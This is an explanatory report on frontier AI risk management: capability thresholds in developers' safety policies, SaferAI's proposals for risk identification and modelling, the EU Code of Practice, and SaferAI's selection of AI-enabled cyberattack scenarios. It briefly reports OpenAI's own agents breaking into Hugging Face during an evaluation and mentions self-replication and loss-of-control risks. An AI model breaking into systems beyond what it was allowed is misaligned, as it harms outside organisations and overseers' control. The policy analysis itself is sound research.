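# Risk Pathway Decomposition and Expert Elicitation in Proposed Frontier AI Risk Management Frameworks

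## Hazards, pathways and risk estimates in frontier AI safety

Frontier AI risk management aims to identify, assess and limit the severe harms that the most capable AI models could cause or help people cause. Many companies that build these models publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, and several academic specialists in risk management think these frameworks fall well short of routine practice among nuclear operators and aircraft makers. They propose that developers break each possible harm into a chain of steps, from the AI capability to the damage, and estimate each part using published evidence and panels of experts.

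A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. Suppose a criminal group wants money from a dental supply firm with forty employees. The group gives an AI model the software behind the firm's remote-login page, and the model finds an unreported flaw. The group uses the flaw to enter the firm's network, copies the customer records, locks the originals and demands payment. The firm loses a week of business and pays the ransom.

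Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to find a flaw in a firm's software, breaks in, copies and locks the firm's data, and demands a ransom. The hazard, or source of possible harm, is the model's ability to find software flaws, which does no harm until someone uses it. A hazard can also be a tendency, such as a model's readiness to act outside its instructions. The criminal group is the threat actor, the person, group or state that uses a hazard to cause harm. The harm is what the firm and its customers suffer, and the risk pathway is the ordered series of steps from hazard to harm. A risk scenario is a particular combination of threat actor, target and pathway that an analyst chooses to study. Some pathways have no threat actor, because an AI system can cause damage that nobody intended.

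Criminals extorted small firms before language models existed, so the group's success does not by itself show that the AI raised the risk. The baseline risk is the estimated risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. Uplift is the change in some part of that risk once the attackers have an AI system of a given capability. If the group breaks into 5 of every 100 firms without the model and 8 of every 100 with it (the numbers are invented), the uplift at the break-in step is three percentage points. An analyst who looked only at that step would miss other effects. The model might leave the success rate unchanged but let the group attack ten times as many firms, or it might let a group with no programmers attack at all.

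### How capability thresholds work

Most developers' frameworks use an if-then rule. If a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve published policies. Nine set capability thresholds, all twelve provide for deployment safeguards, and eleven provide for protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model.

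The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, explained the logic of using two thresholds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A model crosses the first when it has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further safeguards. Crossing this threshold triggers closer assessment and stronger security. The second threshold determines whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. The Forum favors this arrangement for dangers that have not yet appeared, because naming the trigger in advance lets a company avoid spending on safeguards years too early or rushing to add them too late.

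OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, as described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation, which required stronger safeguards. It reported that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected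 systems without a person guiding each step.

Thresholds of this kind are often defined by uplift, so whether a model meets one depends on what "without AI" means. In the wording METR reproduces, OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry compares the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A developer can also compare its model with whatever else is currently on the market. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this choice can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little risk to look alarming but the total keeps growing.

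### The complaint that capability is not risk

The main objection is that OpenAI could carry out the whole Astra sequence without anyone estimating how many organisations would suffer an attack, or how badly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capabilities are sources of risk, and that a capability score should be one input to a risk model whose output is in units of likelihood and harm. In the dental supplier example, a test might show that the model finds 60 per cent of the flaws in a standard set. A reader of that score still wouldn't know how many criminal groups would attempt an attack, which firms they would pick, or whether this firm keeps backups and can refuse to pay. Touzet and colleagues add that the score is also an unreliable input, because performance on one benchmark usually reflects several capabilities.

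In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism of the developers' policies of the time. They found no systematic identification of risks, no assessment using numbers or even rough numerical scores, and no well-defined risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk that must not be exceeded. The missing tolerance concerns them most, because without one, risk can rise with each model while safeguards gradually fall behind. They take their example of a proper tolerance from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For AI they suggest a looser form, a verbal scenario with a number attached, such as at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

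Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) bases its capability thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", on risk pathways. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. The thresholds do not include probability estimates. Google considers the risk from a model that reaches no threshold acceptable because the model should lack the abilities that the severe scenarios require. But if Google has missed a path, a model could be dangerous without reaching any threshold. When a model does reach a misuse threshold, Google weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what rival models already offer and how often related events have happened. It concedes that such assessments "will often involve some level of subjective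 analysis".

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's early policies tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not supply them in time. A February 2026 rewrite loosened these commitments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, still lists capability thresholds in a table, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own because, it argues, the world may be less safe if a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on.

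The same policy also requires something close to what the critics asked for. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that gives its criteria for choosing which threats to assess, the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and an overall assessment. This is much more than a capability score, but the report need not estimate a probability. Anthropic's standard is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and the company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold.

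OpenAI has also promised to revise its framework. The company paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training (training by reward) on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported the halt. One reason was Astra, and the other was an incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and the isolation of research systems, and do not include a numerical estimate of risk.

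Regulators have also built on the capability approach so far. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage METR quotes, calls for signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. California's Senate Bill 53 calls for large developers to provide thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

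Developers have a reasonable defence for not quantifying risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of accidents because they have years of records on how often valves and pumps fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers have no such record, that their product has no single defined use, and that they worry mostly about deliberate misuse, whereas aviation safety deals mainly with unintended failures. Numerical estimates of AI risk tend to come from expert judgement rather than historical data. SaferAI accepts most of this but argues that structured expert judgement, with the uncertainty stated openly, is better than leaving the estimate implicit.

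### Three questions about risk

Both sides of that argument are talking about how to measure. There is a prior matter, and the classic definition of risk brings it out. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick defined risk as the answer to three questions: What can happen? How likely is it? What follows if it does? Touzet and colleagues take this definition as a starting point for AI. In symbols, risk is a set of triplets,

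R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood, xᵢ its consequences, and N the number of scenarios on the list.

Risk identification means finding and describing the scenarios that answer "What can happen?", before anyone judges the size of the risks. Risk estimation means assigning numbers or grades to those scenarios to answer "How likely is it?" and "What follows?"

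The two jobs fail in different ways. Say an analyst lists two scenarios for the dental supplier, again with invented figures. Extortion through a software flaw has a 2 per cent chance per year and would cost $200,000; extortion through a stolen password has a 1 per cent chance and would cost the same. The expected loss is 0.02 × 200,000 + 0.01 × 200,000, or $6,000 a year. With better evidence the analyst might raise the 2 per cent to 3 and the total to $8,000. But suppose criminals can also get in through the company that runs the firm's payroll, with a 4 per cent chance per year and the same loss, and nobody wrote that down. The loss to expect is then $14,000 on the original figures, and no amount of work on the two listed probabilities will reveal why. Completeness, the degree to which a list of scenarios covers the ways harm can occur, is a property of the list, and the arithmetic takes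 the list as it finds it. (Kaplan and Garrick did allow for scenarios that are not on it, with a category of their own.)

International standards separate risk identification from risk analysis. Campos and colleagues take their definition of risk identification from ISO 31010, the standard on risk assessment techniques, which defines it as identifying risks and understanding their nature, including their sources and scenarios. They also follow a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, who compared risk management practices across many industries and found five common steps: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. In that scheme, analysis means estimating the probability and consequences of risks already identified. Developers have begun to use the same division, at least in their published documents. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*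 has separate headings for identifying systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them.

Not all definitions of risk include the scenario. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. Touzet and colleagues consider this too focused on an organisation's own aims to suit dangers to society. They cite with more approval ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition leaves out the question "What can happen?", so the harm must be identified before its probability and severity can be combined.

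The term "risk modelling" further blurs the line between identifying risks and estimating them. Campos and colleagues put risk modelling under identification, alongside reviewing the literature on known risks and open-ended red teaming, which means testing a model for dangers without restricting the search to categories set in advance. Touzet and colleagues say it consists of scenario building and risk estimation, so it covers both. They define scenario building as mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm. This mapping may reveal a victim or a route that nobody had considered, but it starts from a hazard that has already been identified, such as a model's ability to find software flaws.

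### What the other industries have that AI lacks

The proposals borrow from many fields. Touzet and colleagues compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and report that each combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. Campos and colleagues draw on nuclear power and aviation, where analysts trace how an initial failure could spread and also work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Earlier, in 2023, Koessler reviewed which risk assessment techniques would suit developers of advanced AI, and Barrett wrote a detailed risk management profile for language models.

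The borrowing is awkward because of where the scenarios come from. Engineers can work through a reactor's blueprint and ask how each part might fail. They can still overlook something, but they can learn much of what can happen from the design before they estimate anything. Touzet and colleagues themselves stress that AI developers have no such blueprint, because training fits billions or trillions of internal values to data and nobody specifies the result by hand. The list of hazards therefore has to come from somewhere other than the design. The first question about the proposals, before how accurate their probabilities are, is whether breaking harms into steps and consulting experts helps anyone find out what can happen, or only puts numbers on hazards the method already assumes.

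## How SaferAI's framework identifies risks

In the framework that Campos and colleagues published in February 2025, a developer identifies hazards by reading existing work on AI risks and by having testers search the model for dangers that nobody has written down. The developer then uses risk modelling, which the framework also counts as identification, to turn the results into step-by-step scenarios.

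### When a developer may leave a risk out

The literature review starts from published catalogues of risks. Campos and colleagues name two, a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues and the AI Risk Repository, a database run from MIT. A developer may exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer must justify the decision in writing. For example, a developer could easily justify excluding risks from fake video for a model that produces only text.

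Risks are harder to identify when few people have studied them. One example is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, leaves it out of its safety framework, along with other autonomy risks and radiological and nuclear risks. Cohere's reason, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), is that studies of whether these capabilities will arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

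SaferAI's rule would not let a developer exclude a risk because the studies of it are immature. Immature studies probably mean that scientists have not agreed on much yet, and a risk stays on the list unless they agree it is negligible. Cohere in effect requires good evidence before it takes a risk seriously, whereas SaferAI requires it before a developer may set a risk aside. For severe harms SaferAI's default seems right, since the first research on any new danger is bound to be immature.

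Under this rule, a far-fetched risk can stay on the list indefinitely, because scientists seldom publish papers agreeing that such a risk is negligible. In practice, though, the developer can set the risk aside without scientific agreement. After listing its scenarios, the developer is supposed to concentrate on the most severe and probable ones, and the probability of a risk that nobody has studied is a guess. A low guess has almost the same effect as leaving the risk out. Under the framework, the developer should also record its methods, experts and scenarios, and share the record with outside stakeholders who could object.

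The rule does not help with risks that are missing from the literature, because nobody has to justify leaving out a risk they never thought of.

### What a catalogue of known risks can supply

The AI Risk Repository is a meta-review of existing classifications of AI risk. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks extracted from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes two classifications of these risks. One covers how, when and why a risk arises. The other covers subject matter and has seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "False or misleading information".

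The repository mainly helps a developer notice risks it has overlooked. If the developer's own list contains nothing from one of the 24 subdomains, it can check whether it had a reason for leaving that subdomain out. The repository also helps with vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues found that writers on AI risk use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, so two teams could each believe they had covered "manipulation" but have tested for different things.

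The catalogue's 1,725 entries may not all be distinct risks, because different documents often describe the same concern in different words. An early account, MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*, put the total at over 700, less than half of today's figure. The growth comes from adding documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories in a single release. A higher count therefore does not prove that anyone has discovered a new risk.

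A catalogue built this way also lags behind events, because someone has to publish a classification that includes a new danger before the compilers can add it. Victoria McCarron, in *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*, notes that the material added in December 2025 had appeared in 2024 and 2025. A developer about to train a model with new abilities would be consulting a list written with older models in mind. An entry is also usually only a starting point. For a category such as "False or misleading information", the developer still has to work out who would use its model to mislead whom, and what would follow.

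### Searching the model for unlisted dangers

Open-ended red teaming is supposed to fill the gap. Campos and colleagues want both the developer's staff and outside testers to do it, with suitable expertise, enough time and proper access to the model. They also want developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress what the outside testers find. The testers should have a method for exploring the model systematically, but the framework does not set one out, offering only OpenAI's published account of its GPT-4o model as "a good foundation to build upon."

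Its only example of a discovery is long context length. A model's context is the text it can process at once, including any documents the user supplies. Suppose a developer has modelled biological risk on the assumption that the model can help an attacker only with knowledge from its training. That assumption would also justify testing the model with questions but no reference material, and removing dangerous papers from the training data as a safeguard.

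Suppose the developer then lengthens the model's context window so that a user can supply whole papers with a question. The model can learn from those papers and help with material it never saw in training. The threat actor and the harm stay the same, but the test no longer measures the most help an attacker could get, and the safeguard no longer blocks the only source of knowledge. Campos and colleagues conclude that the developer must change its risk model and redo the assessment.

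This correction is useful, but the discovery is modest, because the testers found a new factor affecting biological misuse, which was already on the list. The framework describes the main purpose of red teaming as finding risk factors that the earlier modelling missed. Testers could also find a wholly new kind of harm, but this example isn't one. The discovery also probably didn't need testers. The developer decided to lengthen the context, so an analyst could have spotted the problem by reading the product plan and asking what would change.

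The timetable creates another difficulty. Campos and colleagues put the literature review, most of the risk modelling and the setting of thresholds in the planning phase, before the final training run, because security measures take a long time to build and safety work done well ahead of release is less exposed to commercial pressure. Open-ended red teaming, which searches for unlisted dangers, needs a model to test, so it takes place during training. By the framework's own argument, the developer then has less time to act on the results than during planning, and more reason to play them down.

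### What happens to a finding

A red team may report hundreds of unusual findings, most of them harmless. The framework therefore proposes triage in several stages, with more thorough review as evidence grows that a finding matters. For the early stages, it suggests a fishbone diagram, which shows the observed effect at the head and groups possible causes along the bones. It leaves the remaining stages to the developer.

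The long-context finding might go through triage like this (the details are invented). A tester notices that the model correctly answers a specialist biology question that it failed a month ago. She writes the answer at the head of the diagram and lists possible causes: new training data, the wording of the question, a search tool, the papers she attached. When she removes the papers, the model fails again, so she concludes that they were the cause. A biologist then judges whether such help would make any difference to someone who wanted to do harm. If not, the team records the finding and stops. If so, the people who maintain the risk model add a pathway in which the attacker supplies the documents, estimate its likelihood, and change the test to give the model papers to read.

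The changed test matters because the developer's safeguards depend on it. In the framework, a key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for risk, usually a score on a capability test. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of bypass attempts that succeed. The developer pairs the two in an if-then rule like those in the companies' own policies. Each KRI threshold has a matching KCI threshold, and if the safeguards can't reach it, development stops until they can.

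The risk model connects each pair to the risk tolerance. Write R(k, c) for the yearly risk the model predicts when the capability score is k and the safeguards have strength c, and T for the tolerance. The required safeguard is then the smallest c for which

R(k, c) ≤ T.

A developer that fixes any two of the three quantities can derive the third from the risk model. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 per cent. Campos and colleagues suggest linking test scores to real-world odds through a Delphi survey, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's, but they admit that such links remain difficult to establish.

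If the risk model leaves out long context, the required safeguard will be too weak, and the developer can meet all its thresholds while exceeding its risk tolerance. The framework also lets a developer divide its tolerance among risks like a budget, for example by giving cyber risk a larger share if it plans to improve the model's coding. An unlisted risk still uses up part of this budget, although the developer has allocated nothing to it.

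### How developers score on identification

SaferAI has graded developers on how much of this they commit to. In a study first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total score, with 40 per cent of that quarter for coverage of known risks, 20 per cent for the search for unknown risks and 40 per cent for risk modelling. The revised scores, in per cent, are as follows.

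| Developer | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling | Identification overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 38 | 0 | 29 | 26 |
| Meta | 18 | 0 | 41 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 43 | 0 | 13 | 22 |
| xAI | 25 | 0 | 31 | 22 |
| G42 | 25 | 7 | 15 | 17 |
| Nvidia | 18 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Magic | 25 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Amazon | 13 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
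| Naver | 13 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Cohere | 10 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

Nine of the twelve companies score zero on the search for unknown risks. The other three get a little credit for indicating that testing might reveal new risks, but none commits to a process for finding them. A company can meet the criterion by looking for either new kinds of risk or changes within a known kind. SaferAI gives longer context as an example of such a change.

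OpenAI ranks first on risk identification despite scoring zero on searching for unknown risks before release, because that search counts for only a fifth of the identification score. Identification makes up a quarter of the total, so the search is worth 5 per cent, and a company could in principle score 95 per cent without promising to do it. That is a small share for the one activity in SaferAI's framework aimed at unlisted hazards. Looking for new risks after release is worth a further 1.25 per cent, and Meta does much better there, with 63 per cent.

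SaferAI's test of known-risk coverage is also narrower than the MIT catalogue. For chatbots, SaferAI mainly checks for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control, and it wants companies to break these areas down further. The test is more lenient about exclusions than SaferAI's own framework. A company can justify leaving out a risk by citing scientific consensus, disclosing its own analysis of the threat, or naming outside experts who have endorsed the decision.

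Meta ranks first on risk modelling because it publishes threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent. xAI ranks second, with a five-step account of how someone might use AI in designing a biological or chemical weapon. No company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models. None commits to revising those models when red teaming finds something, so all twelve documents lack the feedback that Campos and colleagues rely on.

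A low overall score may mean little more than that a company's document doesn't resemble SaferAI's framework. SaferAI wrote the framework, derived the criteria from it and did the grading, and Campos, Papadatos and Murray co-wrote both papers. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection and call their benchmark aspirational. They also report that another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI scores them almost equally.

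Bias is a poor explanation for the column of zeros, however, since G42 scores only 7 per cent there. A better objection is that SaferAI grades only what companies commit to in their frameworks. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but work that a company's framework leaves out earns no credit. Some of the frameworks have also changed since they were graded, and Anthropic's grades, for example, apply to its May 2025 policy. The zeros are good evidence that companies had not committed to searching for unknown risks, but they only weakly suggest that no company was doing so.

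### The European Union's version

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to making risk identification a duty. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers of the most advanced models. These providers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

A signatory first lists possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It must consider incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then examines where each risk comes from, using an appendix that lists 14 model capabilities, 10 tendencies, and 13 features of a model's design, release and surroundings. It keeps only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic, which requires,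 among other things, a significant impact on the EU market.

The Code requires signatories to include four risks, whatever their own analysis concludes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its description of loss of control includes self-replication, so a signatory could not use Cohere's argument to leave self-replication out. For other risks, the Code has no equivalent of SaferAI's requirement for scientific agreement. However, one recital takes a similar approach, endorsing precaution where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment and calling for signatories to extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks.

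The Code and SaferAI's framework differ most over open-ended testing. SaferAI uses it to find risks. The Code also requires it, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but places it in the analysis stage, where the signatory is examining a risk already on its list. A team testing for cyberattack abilities might well find something unrelated. The signatory would then have to consider the finding as information about the model the next time it compiled the list, but the Code lacks SaferAI's provision that a significant finding should prompt an immediate revision.

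Under the Code, signatories must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk they identify. They decide how many to develop and in how much detail, so they also choose the actors, targets and pathways. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but an estimate can be a word such as "moderate", and their risk tiers need not use these estimates.

The Code normally requires outside evaluators, who might notice a risk scenario that the company missed. A signatory can do without them if it judges a model to be at least as safe as an earlier one. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, there must be no known difference between the two that would foreseeably raise the risk, and the signatory must foresee no materially different risk scenario. A company that overlooks a new scenario may therefore be exempt from the outside evaluation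 that could have identified it.

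## Choosing scenarios by actor, target and attack type

The EU's Code leaves companies to choose their own scenarios. In December 2025 SaferAI published a procedure for choosing them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in general terms, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. An analyst lists the kinds of attacker, victim and attack, combines them, and discards most of the combinations, leaving a short list of scenarios to turn into risk models.

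Before combining actors, targets and attack types, SaferAI limited its cyber report to economic harm, measured in US dollars, so that all the scenarios share a unit. It acknowledges that cyberattacks also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and can kill people when the target is critical infrastructure. For example, a stalker who uses AI to break into a former partner's phone does serious harm, but a dollar estimate would capture very little of it.

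### Actors, targets and vectors

The team considered five features of an attack: the actor, the target, the vector (the type of attack), the attacker's intent, and the target's level of defence. It kept the first three, reasoning that the target determines the level of defence and that the actor and vector together indicate the intent. This is only roughly true, because small and large firms in the same sector defend themselves differently, and the team later had to split two of its targets by size. The intent is also unclear in its scenario for flooding a bank's website with traffic, where the attackers could want a ransom or just want the site down.

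SaferAI classifies actors on a five-level scale of "operational capacity" (OC) from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues' *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting AI models from theft. OC1 covers amateur attempts lasting several days on a budget of up to $1,000. OC3 covers operations comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals over several months on a budget of up to $1 million. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. Because the scale ranks operations rather than attackers, SaferAI defines an OC3 actor as one whose most capable operations are at OC3.

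SaferAI prefers established taxonomies because other researchers can then repeat the exercise. The five-level scale of operational capacity is still in use, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* matches its own security levels to it. But the scale measures human effort and money, so it has no obvious place for an AI agent that attacks without human direction.

Targets come from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure. The American list has 16 sectors, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency). SaferAI sorts the sectors into four groups:

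- financially attractive and data-rich targets: financial services, healthcare, commercial facilities and information technology;
- espionage and state-interest targets: the defence industry, government facilities and communications;
- critical infrastructure that relies heavily on control systems: energy, water, chemicals and critical manufacturing;
- logistics and national mobility: transport and emergency services.

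That makes 13 sectors. The full list, as the State of Maine gives it, has three more: dams; food and agriculture; and nuclear reactors, materials and waste. SaferAI does not explain why they are missing. An analyst could easily group dams with the other targets that rely heavily on control systems, but food and agriculture would be harder to place.

The choice of attack vectors starts from a 2025 analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, based on incident data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security firm Mandiant. Its seven categories are phishing (deceptive messages), malware, denial of service (overwhelming a service with traffic), zero-day attacks (using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic), and SQL injection and cross-site scripting (two ways of abusing websites).

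SaferAI found that these categories do not describe whole attacks. Phishing may get an attacker a password, but the harm depends on what they do with it. SaferAI therefore consulted cybersecurity experts and defined a fuller set of attacks, including ransomware, sabotage of industrial control systems, and business email compromise, in which a fraudster uses a company's email to redirect payments.

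### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

The methodology paper puts the number of possible combinations at 560 without showing the calculation. The figure matches five actor levels, CISA's 16 sectors and the seven original attack types:

5 × 16 × 7 = 560.

The 560 combinations illustrate how quickly a grid grows, but the nine scenarios in the cyber report cannot be reproduced by eliminating some of them. The team grouped the sectors and revised the attack types along the way, and five actor levels, four target groups and seven attack types would give only 140 combinations.

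| No. | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Financial and data-rich | Phishing, then redirecting invoice payments |
| 2 | OC2 | Financial and data-rich | Buying stolen passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| 3 | OC2 | Financial and data-rich | Phishing with password-stealing malware, then selling the access |
| 4 | OC3 | Financial and data-rich | Denial of service |
| 5 | OC3 | Financial and data-rich, small firm | Exploiting a public-facing application, then stealing and encrypting data |
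| 6 | OC3 | Financial and data-rich, large firm | Same as 5 |
| 7 | OC4 | Infrastructure, small facility | Crossing from office computers to control systems, then sabotage |
| 8 | OC4 | Infrastructure, large facility | Same as 7 |
| 9 | OC5 | Espionage and state-interest | Malware that keeps rewriting itself, then data theft |

Each actor level appears with only one target group, so the scenarios cover five of the 20 possible pairs of actor and group. No scenario covers transport or emergency services. The scenarios also leave out a ransomware gang attacking a water company, because the only attackers of infrastructure are at OC4, the level of leading cyber-capable institutions.

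The detailed profiles are narrower still. Both infrastructure scenarios use American electricity companies as their typical targets, one with about 500,000 customers and the other with 7 to 9 million. The espionage target is a large aerospace and weapons contractor. Murray and colleagues say they often had to narrow a scenario to make its estimates more accurate. As a result, the infrastructure scenarios nominally include waterworks and chemical plants, but their profiles describe electricity companies.

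### The pruning rules

Murray and colleagues give four rules for reducing the combinations to a manageable number in the cyber report:

- Historical prevalence: favour scenarios that historical data show to have been prevalent, such as social engineering and ransomware aimed at corporations.
- Realism: remove scenarios that the team considers unrealistic.
- Expected uplift: include only scenarios where the team expects AI to give non-negligible uplift in the likelihood of success, the volume of attacks, or the ability to target more sophisticated defenders.
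- Removal of duplicates: remove scenarios that are very similar to each other.

SaferAI sets no cut-off for "prevalent" or "non-negligible". It also does not publish the combinations it rejected or which rule removed each one. Another team could apply the same rules to the same lists and choose a different set of nine scenarios, and neither team could show that the other was wrong.

A problem with the expected-uplift rule is that the team must guess how much AI helps in a scenario before deciding whether to estimate it. Later modelling can show that a guess was too high. In two of the nine scenarios, large-firm ransomware and espionage, estimated risk with the AI available at the time was below the baseline, though the team attributes this partly to how the language models it used as estimators handled uncertainty. If a guess is too low, the error goes undetected because nobody models the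 scenario.

The methodology paper has a somewhat different list. It includes historical data and plausibility, but not the removal of duplicates. Instead of one uplift rule, it has three considerations based on the work of Rodriguez and colleagues: the AI capabilities likely to matter most, throughput (how many attacks AI makes possible), and novelty (which previously impossible scenarios might now be possible with AI). Its rule on historical data also allows "a few novel aspects" to vary the scenarios.

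The cyber report's rules include neither provision. The closest equivalent is the part of the expected-uplift rule about more sophisticated defenders. The difference may only be one of wording, but it could affect which scenarios are kept. A rule favoring novelty would be a reason to keep a previously impossible attack. But such an attack has no history, so the prevalence rule counts against it, and the realism rule may remove it.

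Even in the methodology paper, the novelty is fairly modest. Its example is AI that lets attackers strike so often and so widely that defences that used to be sufficient fail, which might mean more attacks on electrical grids or banks. The nine scenarios already include both kinds of target.

### One combination kept and one dropped

Scenario 5 is an example of a combination that stays on the list. It closely resembles the dental supplier example, with an OC3 group attacking a somewhat larger firm of 75 to 250 employees.

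The historical record strongly supports the scenario, since ransomware groups such as LockBit and Ghost have carried out similar attacks. It is also realistic because the firm has only basic security. SaferAI does not explain why it expected uplift here, but comments from experts who later discussed the scenario suggest a plausible reason. They said that technical work, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, takes the most time, and that a capable AI could greatly reduce that work.

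Scenarios 5 and 6 have the same kind of attacker using the same method, but the target in scenario 6 is a larger firm. The duplicates rule might have removed one of them. SaferAI kept both to see whether AI lowers the barriers that stop attackers from taking on larger, better-defended targets, and it paired the two electricity companies for the same reason.

SaferAI illustrates the realism rule by pairing hobbyists (OC1) with critical infrastructure, which they generally can't attack. An example would be a hobbyist trying to shut down a water company's pumps. If the judgement applies to all four infrastructure sectors and all seven original attack types, it removes 28 of the 560 combinations. But it is based on what hobbyists can do now, which is weak evidence about what they could do with a much more capable AI model, and hobbyists may be the attackers whose abilities would change most.

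SaferAI recognises the difficulty when discussing the limits of the cyber report, using the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing site, a target that would probably belong to the missing nuclear sector. If nobody carries out such attacks today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. An analyst can't estimate a percentage increase from zero and would have to propose an absolute number of future attacks without any past record. The realism rule therefore also excludes scenarios that would be hard to estimate with this method, although SaferAI does not give this as a reason for the rule.

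### What the experts contributed

Four cybersecurity experts with complementary backgrounds helped SaferAI develop and refine the list over several rounds. Nine experts later estimated uplift for scenario 5, which was a separate task. SaferAI does not report what the four added or removed, or where they disagreed, so it is hard to tell how much they changed the list.

The clearest sign of expert influence is the revised set of attacks. The seven original categories include phishing but not invoice fraud, and malware but not the sabotage of an electricity grid. Consulting experts added these missing attacks, which combining and pruning the original lists could not have done.

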